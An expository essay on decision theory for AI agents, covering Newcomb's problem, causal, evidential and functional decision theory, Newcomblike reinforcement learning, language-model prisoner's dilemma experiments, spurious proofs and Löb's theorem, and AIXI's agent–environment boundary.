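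James Joyce, a causal decision theorist, rejects Levi's slogan. In his model, an agent's confidence that it will decide on an act rises as the act comes to look better, and this confidence helps bring about the decision. But he also says that nobody should reason "I am likely to do this, so I should", and that a deliberating agent may ignore evidence about what it is likely to do. Liu and Price conclude that the two sides differ mainly over words, because Joyce counts a half-formed intention as a kind of belief and Ramsey and Levi do not.

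Whether a machine predicts its own choices is partly a design decision. Liu and Price point out that a phone could keep predicting its owner's choice while the owner deliberates, so whether "the agent" has a prediction depends on whether the phone counts as part of the agent. A programmer can likewise include or omit a module that forecasts a planner's own output.

This does not settle Newcomb's problem, because an agent may set aside the thought "I will probably one-box" and still believe "if I one-box, the closed box is probably full". The evidential argument relies only on the second belief. To remove that belief as well, one has to hold that an agent should treat its act as independent of everything except the act's effects. Price has written something close to this, although he is an evidentialist. The dispute is then about whether the contents of the box can count as an effect.

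### Predictors of programs and of people

Software is easier to predict than people are, since anyone with a copy of a program can run it in advance on the situation it is about to face. Two copies of a deterministic program given the same input must produce the same output. Adding randomness gives only limited protection against prediction. A program can draw random numbers that outsiders cannot guess, but a predictor may still be able to work out the probability of each action from the source code, or can estimate it by running the program many times.

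Some critics of CDT reply that people live among predictors too, and that problems like Newcomb's are the norm. Employers and landlords form quick impressions from a person's face, voice and reputation, and these carry some information about how the person will behave. Suppose a confident-looking candidate will get a job worth $100,000 whether they speak boldly or timidly in the interview. A shy-looking candidate won't get it either way, and speaking boldly will cause them embarrassment as bad as losing $10. Once the interview starts, the employer has already formed an impression of the candidate's demeanour, so speaking timidly can't leave the candidate worse off and may spare them the embarrassment. But if people who know that they are going to be timid look shy, anyone who reasons this way will look shy and lose the job.

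One objection is that the correlation alone doesn't make the interviewer a predictor. A lifelong fear of ridicule might cause both the shy look and the timid speech, as the lesion causes both smoking and cancer. Resolving to speak boldly would then do nothing for the candidate's demeanour. A real predictor relies on a signal that would have been different if the person's way of deciding had been different. This is hard to establish for an interviewer's first impression, but much easier for a predictor that runs the agent's current code, because any change to how the program decides also changes the code the predictor runs. Programs are therefore more likely than people to face real predictors, even if people meet many weak ones.

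### Learning when the reward depends on the policy

*Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) examines what happens to ordinary reinforcement learners in such situations. One of its examples is a self-driving car. If a single car chooses at random each day whether to drive carefully or aggressively, careful driving will probably work better. But once a company has put many careful cars on the road, other drivers learn that these cars are timid and start cutting in front of them, which makes careful driving less effective.

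A policy is the set of probabilities with which an agent takes each action in each state. In the standard model of reinforcement learning, the reward and next state depend only on the current state and action. Bell and colleagues define a Newcomblike decision process as one in which the reward and next state may also depend directly on the policy. They study value-based learners, such as Q-learning programs, which come to favour the action with the highest estimated value.

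In their version of Newcomb's problem, the predictor fills the closed box with a probability equal to the learner's own probability of one-boxing. Call this probability q. With the usual prizes (the paper uses smaller ones), the expected payoffs are:

- closed box only: q × 1,000,000
- both boxes: (q × 1,000,000) + 1,000
- average over the whole policy: (q × 999,000) + 1,000

| Probability of one-boxing, q | When it takes the closed box only | When it takes both boxes | Average for the policy |
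|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 | $1,000,000 |
| 0.9 | $900,000 | $901,000 | $900,100 |
| 0.5 | $500,000 | $501,000 | $500,500 |
| 0.1 | $100,000 | $101,000 | $100,900 |
| 0 | $0 | $1,000 | $1,000 |

Taking both boxes pays $1,000 more than taking one at every value of q. A learner that keeps trying both actions and estimates their values accurately will therefore shift towards two-boxing. As it does, the predictor fills the box less often, and the learner ends up with $1,000 a round, although always taking one box would have earned it $1,000,000 a round.

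Bell and colleagues proved a general result that explains this. Suppose a learner eventually takes only the actions it estimates to be best, and its estimates become accurate if its policy settles down. Then it can settle only on a policy under which every action it takes is a best action, given that the predictor is responding to that policy. Philosophers call such a policy ratifiable. In this version of Newcomb's problem, the only ratifiable policy is always to take both boxes. The result depends on enough exploration, since a learner that stopped trying both boxes early on might never discover that doing so adds $1,000, and might keep taking only one.

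The outcome also depends on whether the predictor forecasts each act or knows only the agent's probabilities. If it forecast each act with 99% accuracy, the learner would find that one-boxing paid far more on average, and the same learning rule would lead it to one-box. Bell and colleagues note that this version fits the standard model and doesn't need their results. They consider their own version more realistic for AI, since an outsider may know a program's probabilities without being able to foresee its random draws.

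Some learners never settle on a policy. In one experiment, Death predicts the agent's policy and waits in Damascus or Aleppo accordingly. The agent gets 10 for avoiding Death, 0 for meeting Death in Damascus and 5 for meeting Death in Aleppo. The best policy, and the only ratifiable one, is to go to Aleppo two thirds of the time. One learner chose actions at random, favoring those with higher estimated value, and became less random over time. Across at least 20,000 runs at each setting, it reliably found the best policy if its randomness fell slowly enough. A learner that nearly always takes the action with the highest estimated value cannot settle on any such mixture.

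The researchers also tried rock-paper-scissors against an opponent that uses the learner's own probabilities, with 1 point for a win, 0 for a draw and −10 for a loss. Both kinds of learner kept swinging between actions in the published runs. The researchers suspect that neither would ever settle, but have not proved it for this game.

Assuming independence can lead value-based learners to choose badly, because they compare actions while holding the policy fixed, even though the predictor responds to the policy. Other researchers have studied learners that assign values to whole policies. These learners do converge on the best of the policies they consider, but Bell and colleagues think it is unclear how practical this approach is. They also expect most real situations to be only partly Newcomblike, because most of what surrounds a self-driving car, for example, responds to what the car does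 and not to its policy.

### Functional decision theory

Functional decision theory (FDT), the newer rival to CDT and EDT that MacAskill criticised, offers a fix for agents that reason about their choices. Yudkowsky and Soares say an agent should ask which output of its decision procedure would have the best results if every copy and accurate model of the procedure also gave that output.

Their simplest case is a prisoner's dilemma between twins who reason identically in separate rooms. If both cooperate, each gets $1,000,000, and if both defect, each gets $1,000. If only one defects, the defector gets $1,001,000 and the other gets nothing. A causal agent defects because its choice can't affect its twin's, so the twins end up with $1,000 each. An FDT agent cooperates because it reasons that its twin will reach the same conclusion it does.

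Yudkowsky and Soares compare the twins to two calculators on opposite sides of the world that are both adding 6288 and 1048. Neither affects the other, but anyone who sees 7336 on one can infer what the other displays. A good predictor is like the second calculator because it contains a model of the agent's procedure. The lesion contains no such model, so FDT recommends smoking as well as one-boxing. A causal agent would commit itself to one-boxing before the prediction, but it would see no point in committing itself not to smoke.

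MacDermott and colleagues make the comparison exact by adding the agent's decision rule to the graph. One arrow runs from the rule to the act and another from the rule to the way the predictor makes its forecast. In Newcomb's problem, the theories handle these arrows differently:

- EDT cuts nothing. The act is evidence about the rule, and the rule is evidence about the forecast.
- CDT sets the act and cuts the arrow from the rule to the act, so the act carries no information about the forecast.
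- FDT sets the rule. It cuts the arrows into the rule and keeps both arrows out of it, so the act and the forecast change together.

The theories also differ on two other problems. In one, both of Newcomb's boxes are transparent, and the predictor fills the second only if it predicts that the agent would leave the $1,000 behind if it saw both boxes full. In the other, the agent plays a prisoner's dilemma against a program with identical source code. The table includes "updateless CDT", which chooses a rule by its physical effects, as if the agent had not yet looked in the boxes.

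| Theory | Newcomb's problem | Transparent boxes, both full | Identical program |
|---|---|---|---|
| EDT | one box | both boxes | cooperate |
| CDT | both boxes | both boxes | defect |
| Updateless CDT | one box | one box | defect |
| FDT | one box | one box | cooperate |

An agent that chooses a rule instead of an act will therefore one-box, but this alone won't make it cooperate with an identical program, because physically altering the rule in one computer leaves the other computer unchanged. FDT adds a logical arrow between the two copies, though nobody has a general method for finding such arrows. MacDermott and colleagues point out that CDT can rely on randomised experiments, whereas no equivalent experiment shows what would follow if an algorithm had a different output. Yudkowsky and Soares call this perhaps the largest open problem for their theory.

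### Schwarz's objections

The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, in *On Functional Decision Theory*, objects to both the advice and the foundations of functional decision theory (FDT). Suppose you have done something that would ruin you if it became public, and a blackmailer will keep quiet for a single payment of $1. Blackmailers are good, though not perfect, at predicting who will pay. Under FDT, you should refuse, because people who refuse seldom get blackmailed. Schwarz replies that you are already being blackmailed, so avoiding blackmail isn't one of your options, and that refusing would be insane.

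A commenter answered that those who refuse face this choice less often and so do better overall. Schwarz conceded that selfish FDT agents often do better on average across a population. But he prefers to compare theories within a given decision problem, however the agent came to be in it, and there CDT generally does better. Another defender suggested that you can't be sure you are the real victim, since you might be the version of you that the blackmailer imagines when predicting your response. Schwarz said he was sure he was real. A program would have less reason to be sure, because a predictor might actually be running it as a test.

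Schwarz's second case is harder for FDT. You are deciding whether to have children, and you know that having them would make you miserable. Your father probably faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, you would probably not exist, and you would rather exist unhappily than not at all. FDT therefore recommends having children, and its followers lead worse lives than followers of causal decision theory. The first commenter argued that the story is inconsistent if every ancestor was certain to reason this way. Schwarz replied that he meant the connection to be only probable, and that he saw no statistical sense in which FDT agents did better.

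The objection to FDT's foundations is that it requires an agent to suppose something impossible. If a procedure outputs "one box", then "this procedure outputs two boxes" is false in the same way as a wrong sum. In ordinary mathematics anything follows from a falsehood, including any claim about what the closed box contains. Yudkowsky and Soares had argued that mathematicians reason comfortably about unproved conjectures, some of which must be false, and that an agent needs to handle only a narrow range of such questions. This argument works best for an agent that hasn't yet worked out its own output. It is less clear what an agent should suppose when it already knows its output.

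Schwarz proposes getting the benefits of cooperation by changing what agents want. An agent that follows causal decision theory will cooperate with its twin if it cares about the twin's prison sentence as much as its own, and one so proud that it would rather be ruined than pay will rarely attract blackmailers. Such agents would still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, but Schwarz thinks the problem almost never arises in a world like ours. That is much less certain for software that others can copy and run.

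Schwarz also complained that Yudkowsky and Soares never properly explain what it means for FDT to "outperform" its rivals. Sjölander makes a similar complaint about decision theorists in general and proposes measuring a theory by the average payoff it would produce if a policy-maker could make a whole population follow it. In his graph of Newcomb's problem, the agent's decision theory has an arrow to the prediction, but the act does not. Let Δ be how much more often the predictor would forecast two-boxing if everyone followed CDT than if everyone followed EDT. Compared with EDT, CDT gains each agent the $1,000 in the open box but loses them Δ × $1,000,000 on average. CDT therefore does better only if Δ is below 0.001, assuming that agents have accurate beliefs and that EDT agents one-box.

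This resembles the earlier condition on how far the forecast varies with the choice, but the two can differ. A predictor that relied on age and education might have an excellent record because people of different backgrounds tend to choose differently. If the policy-maker then taught everyone a new decision theory, the forecasts would stay the same, so Δ would be zero and CDT would do better. A predictor that ran the agent's current code would have a Δ close to 1. A predictor's track record alone therefore can't show whether changing a machine's decision procedure would change the forecast, and the machine's designer should find this out.

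### Do language models treat similar players as independent?

Language models fit the twin's role well, since two agents may run on the same model. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on a single round of the prisoner's dilemma. Each player gets 2 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0. The instructions told each model to maximise its own points and gave a percentage for how similar the other agent's decision-making was to its own, meaning how similarly the two reason and reach conclusions on the same strategic problem. The researchers varied this figure from 0% to 100% in steps of ten and collected ten responses for each setting.

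When the instructions left out similarity, every model except the older GPT-4o defected essentially every time. With the similarity score included, the results were:

- Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen 3.5 27B always defected at 0% and always cooperated at 100%. They reached full cooperation somewhere between 60% and 80%.
- GPT-5.4 mini defected at every level. Its written reasoning tended to treat the other player as a separate decision-maker that it could not influence, as CDT does.
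- Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most often at 80% similarity, in 70% of its responses, but returned to defecting every time at higher scores.
- GPT-4o mixed the two actions throughout, with cooperation rising slowly.

Some models treated the score, s, as the probability that the other player would make the same choice, and usually assumed that the other player would otherwise defect. Under that assumption, cooperating is worth 2 × s and defecting is worth 1, so cooperating is better when s is above 50%. A few responses instead assumed that a player who didn't match would make the opposite choice, which raises the threshold to 75%.

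The researchers then made cooperation more valuable by giving each player extra points whenever the other cooperated. With 3 extra points the 50% threshold falls to 20%, and with 7 it falls to about 11%. Gemini, DeepSeek and Gemma came close to full cooperation at scores of 10% to 30%. Another model checked the written reasoning for 17 possible justifications and found that the players mostly cited their own payoffs and rarely mentioned the common good. This suggests that the players cooperated because they expected to gain from it, although written reasoning is an imperfect guide to what produced a choice.

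These results show how models respond to a statement about similarity, which may have little to do with how similar the players are. In another experiment, Kundu and colleagues told five of the models where the score supposedly came from, naming sources that ranged from moral dilemmas to coin tosses and die rolls. Gemini and Claude cooperated even when the source was random. Only DeepSeek and Gemma gave less weight to random sources, and when one gave a score of 100%, DeepSeek still cooperated about 25% of the time and Gemma about 67%.

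The researchers also calculated real similarity scores from how often pairs of models gave the same answers. Scores from a very hard knowledge test were low, and the models earned an average of 1.02 points, close to the 1 point for mutual defection. With scores from moral dilemmas, the average rose to 1.73. When the models instead judged how similar they were on the knowledge test, after reading each other's answers and explanations, they gave much higher scores and earned 1.62. Kundu and colleagues warn that someone could use fabricated scores to manipulate agents already in use. A model that cooperates because of a meaningless score naively assumes that the two choices are linked, and it gets nothing if the other player defects.

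## What goes wrong when the agent is part of the world it reasons about?

The language models in these experiments learned about the other player from their instructions. A program that can read its own source code, and the code of the world around it, could try to work out the consequences of its options for itself. Soares and Fallenstein point out a puzzle that arises if the program and its world are both deterministic. The program is going to take exactly one action, but to choose well, it has to work out what would happen if it took each of the others. A complete description of the world already implies that it won't take them, so the program has to reason about what would follow from something impossible.

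EDT and CDT both run into difficulty here. EDT needs the probability of each outcome given each action:

P(outcome | action) = P(outcome and action) / P(action)

If the agent is certain that it won't take an action, P(action) is zero and the formula is undefined. Making the agent slightly uncertain about what it will do fixes this, but the answer may still not be sensible. Suppose an agent almost always takes a poor action, and takes the best one only when a cosmic ray disturbs its circuits. If it takes the best action, it has probably malfunctioned and would pay a large sum to be reset. EDT may therefore rate the best action below the poor one, even though a working agent would lose nothing by taking it.

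CDT avoids this by setting the action from outside, but that requires a model in which the action is a single variable. A detailed enough model of a computer has variables for transistors but none for "the action". Someone has to decide which part of the machinery counts as the action, which is hard if the agent runs on several machines at once. A one-variable model may also leave out important side effects of working out what to do, such as the computer overheating when some choices take more computation than others. Soares and Fallenstein thought that causal graphs could probably represent such cases, but they did not know how.

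### A tournament for programs

*Decision Theories*, by the forum contributor orthonormal (2012), uses an imaginary tournament to make the puzzle precise. Each entrant submits a program, which plays one-off games such as the prisoner's dilemma against other programs. Each program can read its opponent's source code and the code of the game. Programs keep no memory between rounds, and some opponents may be exact copies. Each entrant wants to maximize their program's expected winnings.

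A cautious program could always play its part of a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies from which neither player gains by departing alone. In rock-paper-scissors, this means choosing each move a third of the time. But if the opponent's code shows that it always plays rock, the program should obviously play paper. The post therefore considers a program that tries to deduce what will happen, and calls its method "naive decision theory":

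1. For each possible output, assume that the program gives that output and try to prove what payoff follows.
2. If this succeeds for every output, give the one with the highest payoff.
3. If it fails for any output, play a Nash equilibrium strategy.

The third step is necessary because no program can correctly deduce the output of every other program. It also seems to make the method safe, since the worst result should be an equilibrium. But the method can fail in a game with no opponent at all, in which the program gets $1 for outputting *a* and $10 for outputting *b*. We want it to reason like this:

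1. If the output is *a*, the payoff is $1.
2. If the output is *b*, the payoff is $10.
3. So output *b*.

The following reasoning is equally consistent:

1. The output is *a*.
2. If the output is *a*, the payoff is $1.
3. If the output is *b*, the payoff is $0.
4. So output *a*.

The third line looks false, but it is true in the logic that automated provers use. In that logic, "if P then Q" is a material implication, which is false only when P is true and Q is false:

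| The output is *b* | The payoff is $0 | "If the output is *b*, the payoff is $0" |
|---|---|---|
| true | true | true |
| true | false | false |
| false | true | true |
| false | false | true |

When the program outputs *a*, the last row applies. The statement is true only because the program doesn't output *b*, and it would still be true if $0 were replaced by a million dollars. Such a statement is a spurious counterfactual. The program treats it as information about what *b* would pay and therefore outputs *a*, which makes the statement true.

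### How the program can prove its own output

Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, explains how the program can prove "the output is *a*" before it has chosen anything. According to nLab's *Löb's theorem*, if a formal system can prove "if S is provable, then S is true", it can prove S itself. This is surprising, because one might expect a reliable system to be able to prove the if-then sentence for every S, including the false ones.

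Benson-Tilsen (2014), in *UDT with Known Search Order*, applies the theorem to almost the same game, with payoffs of 5 and 10. With the payoffs used here, the argument goes as follows:

1. Suppose there is a proof that the program outputs *a*.
2. Then there is a proof that it doesn't output *b*, and so a proof of "if the output is *b*, the payoff is $0".
3. The program finds that proof, and it also finds the ordinary proof that *a* pays $1. Since $1 is more than $0, it outputs *a*.
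4. So if it is provable that the program outputs *a*, then it does output *a*.
5. The program's own formal system can carry out steps 1 to 4. By Löb's theorem, it can therefore prove that the program outputs *a*.

If the formal system proves only true statements, the program outputs *a* and collects $1. The argument depends on step 3, where the program has to find the spurious proof about *b* before the genuine one, and the system must be able to prove that the program searches in this order. Benson-Tilsen notes that these conditions can't always hold, since otherwise the same argument would show that the program outputs *b*, a contradiction. The danger comes from what the program can prove about its own search order.

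orthonormal considers some quick repairs. We could forbid the program to use any line of the form "the output is *a*". But logicians can encode statements about programs as statements about numbers, and there are too many possible encodings for any program to recognise them all. The program could prove an innocent-looking fact of arithmetic that amounts to a statement about its own output.

*An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* (cousin_it, 2012) shows that we also can't rely on genuine proofs being shorter and therefore found first. Its agent gets 5 for action 1 and 10 for any other action. If the agent is given a valid proof that some action is best, it takes that action. A helper program searches for a proof that action 1 gives 5 and that every other action gives at most 5. If the helper finds one, the agent takes action 1, and the claim about the other actions becomes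 true because the agent takes none of them. By Löb's theorem, the helper does find such a proof. The proof is valid, so the agent takes action 1 and gets 5 instead of 10.

cousin_it warns that something similar could happen by accident, without a malicious helper. Suppose the world has to run a long calculation before paying out the 10. The genuine proof then has to work through that calculation, which the spurious proof can skip. If the programmers tell the agent to look first at actions that are likely to have short proofs, it may find the spurious proof first. If the long calculation led to a payment of 0 instead of 10, the agent might choose correctly because of a spurious proof, and nobody watching its choices would notice anything wrong.

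Another repair is to have the program prove only how its opponent would respond to each output, then look up the payoffs in a table. The table has to come from a trusted source, because the program can't safely work out the payoffs from the game's code. The program could still be misled about the opponent, and so take both boxes in Newcomb's problem or defect against its own copy.

### Would a working programmer ever meet this problem?

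One commenter on orthonormal's post said that applied mathematicians who write decision-making software never run into the problem. They represent the program's output by a symbol, put that symbol wherever the program's code appears in the problem, and try different values for it, rather than giving a theorem prover the program's own source code. In the example, the payoff is $1 if the symbol is *a* and $10 if it is *b*, so the program picks *b*. The commenter added that real programs wouldn't have time to get through the long self-referential arguments anyway.

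orthonormal replied that this was no longer naive decision theory. Substituting a symbol is a good way to avoid spurious counterfactuals, but it is already a different theory, from the family that includes CDT and timeless decision theory, a forerunner of FDT. Limited time was no defence either, because the first example of the problem had involved a program that checks only proofs below a certain length. The commenter concluded that they were arguing over a definition.

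The reply is correct about the theory, and the commenter is probably right about most software. If a programmer has already stated how the payoff depends on the output, treating the output as a free variable leads to the same choice as a correct analysis of the program. In the terms used earlier, it is a simplifying assumption. The difficulty returns when the program must decide for itself where the variable belongs. In Newcomb's problem, a program that substitutes the variable only for its own act will take both boxes, while one that also substitutes it inside the predictor's model will take one. Soares and Fallenstein ask how a program could recognise a copy of itself that someone has written in another programming language or deliberately disguised. They also mention an opponent that copies the agent 80% of the time and does the opposite otherwise, which a program could not represent just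 by finding exact copies of itself.

Another commenter thought the tournament was ill-posed. Ordinarily, a player's method of deciding isn't part of the game, and opponents see only its moves. Letting opponents read its code changes the game, and no method can then be best against everyone, because for any method D there could be an opponent that defects against users of D and cooperates with everyone else. The commenter suggested that entrants instead estimate how likely each possible opponent is and submit the program with the highest expected winnings.

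orthonormal answered that an opponent trying to maximise its own payoffs would not punish a player just for using a certain decision theory, so such opponents should be uncommon. There are also real situations in which each side can partly see how the other decides, such as a cold war between two powers with spies in each other's governments. The commenter's proposal is a reasonable way for a person to choose a program. But the entrant stands outside the tournament, and the same advice would not tell a program inside it how to reason about its own output. Nor does the objection explain away the failure in the game with payoffs of $1 and $10, where there is no opponent to read anyone's code.

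### Playing chicken

Vladimir Nesov proposed a remedy. Before the program compares payoffs, it looks for a proof that it will not take one of its available actions. If it finds such a proof, it immediately takes that action. People call this "playing chicken with the universe".

The rule prevents such proofs. If the program found a proof that it would not output *b*, it would output *b*, and its formal system would have proved something false. So if the system is sound, no such proof exists. The program therefore can't derive "if the output is *b*, the payoff is $0" from the fact that it won't output *b*. It finds the real payoffs and takes the $10.

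Benson-Tilsen proved that, in a simple model, only playing chicken is guaranteed to work. The agent can ask an oracle whether any given statement has a proof, which no real computer could do. For each action, it goes through the possible payoffs in some order and records the first one it can prove. If it first asks whether *a* pays $1 and whether *b* pays $0, it ends up with $1. To be sure of choosing the best action whatever the payoffs are, it must start with the highest possible payoff for every action. This amounts to playing chicken, because if the agent could prove that it won't take an action, it could also prove that the action pays the maximum, and it would then choose an action with that payoff recorded.

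One disadvantage of playing chicken is that the program deliberately prevents itself from knowing what it will do. Benson-Tilsen says it is unclear whether the program would keep the rule if it could rewrite its own code. A commenter on orthonormal's post imagined a president who proves that they won't press the nuclear button and therefore presses it. Nesov argued that the president will never find such a proof if the reasoning is sound. But the rule would be dangerous in a system with an undetected inconsistency, because such a system can prove anything.

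The rule also extends poorly to agents that reason with probabilities, for which it would become "take any action whose probability is zero." In one framework that Benson-Tilsen discusses, this might only raise the probability to an infinitesimal, a positive number smaller than any ordinary fraction.

Forum contributors have also devised a problem in which a program loses money by following the chicken rule. Action 1 pays $10, unless there is a proof that the program won't take it, in which case it pays nothing. Action 2 always pays $5. No such proof exists, so the program would get $10 from action 1. But the program's formal system can't prove its own consistency, so it can't rule out that such a proof exists. As far as the system can prove, the program would take action 1 only because of the chicken rule, and would then get nothing. The program therefore takes the $5.

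*Two Issues with Playing Chicken with the Universe* calls the rule a hack. Suppose we have brain scans of someone who will choose 5, and we know how a predictor uses such scans. We can then prove that the predictor will forecast 5. If we now suppose that the person chooses 10, an accurate predictor should forecast 10, which contradicts what we proved. The person's refusal to predict their own choice doesn't prevent this contradiction.

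Soares and Fallenstein found a similar limit in their proof-searching method, which looks for proofs of the best outcome first. The method works when a program uses it to reason about itself, but it can fail when evaluating another program. Suppose the other program always outputs "Low", although "High" would be worth 3, "Medium" 2 and "Low" 1. The method can prove that this program never outputs "Medium". It can therefore prove that if the program outputs "Medium", the outcome is worth 3, and it may recommend "Medium". Soares and Fallenstein ask whether it makes sense to say what would happen if such a program "chose" differently, and whether a rock with "Low" written on it would count as an agent too.

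A program can also do badly even when all its reasoning is correct. In a game that Soares and Fallenstein describe, a person and a program each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player gets the number of dollars they wrote down. Otherwise, neither gets anything. The person knows only that the program is a very good predictor, and so writes 9. The program simulates the person, predicts the 9 and writes 1. It gets only $1 because the person chose 9 knowing that the program was likely to predict it.

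### An agent that assumes it is alone

An earlier forum post by snarles, also called *Naive Decision Theory*, asked why an advanced AI would need any of this. In its proposal, which involves no proof search, the AI makes a single decision, which is how to rewrite its own code within a length limit. For each possible program, it predicts the state of the universe at some distant date, perhaps 10 billion years away, and it installs the program with the best predicted result. The prediction should allow for the program rewriting itself again later. The only condition is that no other agent in the universe can modify itself.

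cousin_it objected that the hard part was hidden in the predictions. A badly chosen set of predictions can make itself true by influencing what the AI does, much as a spurious counterfactual does. The condition is also risky. Suppose that an alien AI worked out long ago that humanity would build a machine of this kind, and committed itself to a ruinous war unless it received 99% of our resources. Our AI would infer this as soon as it started and would hand them over. The alien made the threat only because it foresaw that response. Distant copies of the AI might also end up fighting one another when they could have cooperated.

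snarles answered that we could probably count on a million years or more before meeting anyone else, so the AI could work out a better decision theory in its spare time. cousin_it replied that an AI built to assume that it is alone won't believe in other agents even when it sees them. It might go on planting beautiful gardens as alien ships circled overhead, and treat a request for weapons as a mistake.

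Another participant said the condition was unnecessary because the AI's probability model could include other agents. That deals with the gardens but brings back the question of how those agents respond to the way the AI decides. Other commenters mentioned how much computation the proposal would require, since each possible program might rewrite itself many times. One said the proposal sounded a lot like AIXI.

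### AIXI's boundary

AIXI, Hutter's mathematically defined agent, shows what happens to these problems when an agent has to learn what its world is like. At each step it takes an action and receives a percept, which consists of an observation and a reward. It begins with a list of every environment that a certain broad class of programs can describe. Each environment ν assigns probabilities to percepts given the actions so far, and AIXI combines these into an overall prediction:

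ξ(percepts | actions) = Σ w(ν) × ν(percepts | actions)

The weight w(ν) is 2^−K(ν), where K(ν) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes ν. Simple environments therefore start with more weight. AIXI updates the weights as percepts arrive and plans its actions to maximise expected total reward.

Actions appear in this formula only as inputs. None of the environments on the list produces AIXI's actions or alters the way it chooses them. This is called the Cartesian boundary, after Descartes's separation of mind and matter. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) compares AIXI to someone playing a video game, who watches the screen and presses buttons but doesn't believe that the game is running their mind. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) calls such agents "dualistic" and says that the best current theories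 of rational agency make similar assumptions. A dualistic agent has to be larger than its environment, and it doesn't usually reason about itself.

The boundary between agent and environment causes problems when two AIXI agents interact. AIXI is guaranteed to predict accurately only if the true environment is on its list of possible environments with positive weight. This condition is called a "grain of truth". The list contains only environments whose probabilities a program can approximate from below, by producing estimates that rise towards the correct value. AIXI's own behaviour is harder to compute than these probabilities, because AIXI has to compare plans across the whole list. A world that contains another AIXI is therefore not on the list, so the guarantee does not apply. Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, point out that two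 such agents are not guaranteed to learn to predict each other or reach a Nash equilibrium.

Adding the missing agent to the list doesn't solve the problem. Suppose two agents each have a list of policies the other might be following. Adding the first agent's actual policy to the second agent's list changes the second agent's beliefs and may change its best policy. The new policy may be missing from the first agent's list. Adding it there may change the first agent's policy, and so on. We need a list that already contains the best policies of agents that use that list.

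### Letting the agent predict itself

The most direct way to remove AIXI's boundary is to predict actions and percepts together as one long sequence. Wyeth and Hutter studied this version, which they call "joint AIXI", and found that it can fail to learn a very simple environment in which each percept copies the preceding action. For some sequences of actions, the probability it gives to the whole run of correct copies shrinks towards zero. The original AIXI doesn't have this problem, because its list of environments includes the copying one.

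These sequences are extremely irregular, and no program could generate them. Wyeth and Hutter chose them as a worst case and don't know whether joint AIXI would ever act that way. They also proved that rescaling joint AIXI's predictions so the probabilities add up to 1 lets it learn any deterministic environment of the relevant kind, whatever actions it takes. The worst-case result therefore proves that the direct approach has no general guarantee, but not that the agent would behave badly in practice.

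A more successful approach uses a "reflective oracle", an imaginary device that answers questions about programs that can themselves consult the device. Ordinarily this would lead to contradictions, because a program could ask the device whether the program itself will output 1 and then do the opposite. A reflective oracle avoids the contradiction by answering some questions at random, so that this program outputs 1 half the time. Researchers used it to define a version of AIXI whose list of possible worlds includes ones containing other agents of the same kind.

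Wyeth and Hutter think highly of this reflective AIXI. Some reflective oracles are computable in the limit, meaning a program could produce a series of guesses that eventually settles on the right answers. But the agent still has unlimited computing power, and Wyeth and Hutter think it is unclear how the agent would handle self-improvement.

Reflective AIXI can model other agents like itself, but it still leaves itself out of the environment it models. Meulemans and colleagues replace Reflective AIXI's list of environments with a list of universes, each of which produces the agent's actions as well as its percepts. The agent therefore learns about its universe partly from its own actions. If the universe contains similar agents, its actions are also evidence about theirs.

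We can see the difference in a prisoner's dilemma with the payoffs from the language-model experiments: 2 points each for cooperating, 1 each for defecting, and 3 and 0 if only one player defects. Suppose that an agent thinks it equally likely that it and its near-copy will both cooperate or that both will defect. An agent that leaves itself out of its model takes the other player's chance of cooperating to be one half, whatever it does itself:

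- cooperate: (0.5 × 2) + (0.5 × 0) = 1
- defect: (0.5 × 3) + (0.5 × 1) = 2

An agent whose list consists of universes learns which one it is in by acting. If it cooperates, it can rule out the universe in which both defect, so cooperating is worth 2 and defecting is worth 1.

This result depends on the evidential rule as well as on removing the boundary. If the same agent followed CDT, updating its beliefs on its percepts but not on its actions, it would defect. Meulemans and colleagues chose the evidential rule partly because it opens up new ways to cooperate. They also note that today's large AI models estimate ordinary conditional probabilities and don't easily allow the interventions that CDT requires. Someone who rejects EDT can therefore accept their account of how an agent should model itself but reject their conclusion about how it should act.

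The paper's main results show that if the true universe is on such an agent's list, the agent's predictions converge to the truth, even when the other agents are also learning. A group of these agents eventually comes close to a "subjective embedded equilibrium", in which each agent's policy is best according to its own beliefs, including its beliefs about how its choices are correlated with the others' choices. Under further conditions, the agents converge to an equilibrium based on the actual correlations.

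Meulemans and colleagues also show that an agent will expect such correlations if it starts by treating simpler universes as more likely. A universe with two similar agents has a shorter description than one with two unrelated agents, because the description can include their shared code once and use it twice. They prove that an agent with this starting assumption always believes that its policy and its environment carry some information about each other, although the connection may be too weak to change a decision. They also prove that a suitable predictor exists. Its hypotheses include all computable universes, as well as universes containing agents that use the same predictor. This gives the agents their grain of truth and ends the regress of each trying to model the other.

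The framework deals with the puzzle about impossible actions by requiring the agent to give every action some positive probability, so that it can always calculate what to expect if it takes that action. Soares and Fallenstein's cosmic-ray example shows that these expectations can still be wrong. An agent that is almost sure it won't take an action must base its expectations on the few unlikely universes in which it does, and those universes may be unusual in other ways. Learning may not correct the mistake, because accurate prediction is guaranteed only for the agent's actual policy, and the agent may never try the action it is wrong about.

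### Is the boundary an ordinary convenience?

Some people think the Cartesian boundary gets too much attention, and others criticise theorists for assuming it. In one forum exchange, a critic listed the boundary and unlimited computing power among the unrealistic assumptions of agent foundations. Someone replied that both are standard in machine learning, where researchers separate an agent from its environment and prove theorems about networks of unlimited size. The people working on agent foundations were the ones trying to do without the boundary, while many practitioners considered it good enough for tasks such as predicting the next word.

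Running one program inside another makes no difference as long as nothing outside the inner program depends on how it works. A different sceptic gave the example of a drawing program, which works the same on a virtual machine as on an ordinary computer. Treating an agent as separate from its environment is similarly harmless for a program learning an Atari game, because no move in the game can damage its memory or reveal its code to an opponent. This simplification can also be good enough for designing a robot vacuum cleaner, although the robot is a physical object in the room it cleans. It is much less safe for a system that can change its own hardware or that deals with people who have copies of its code.

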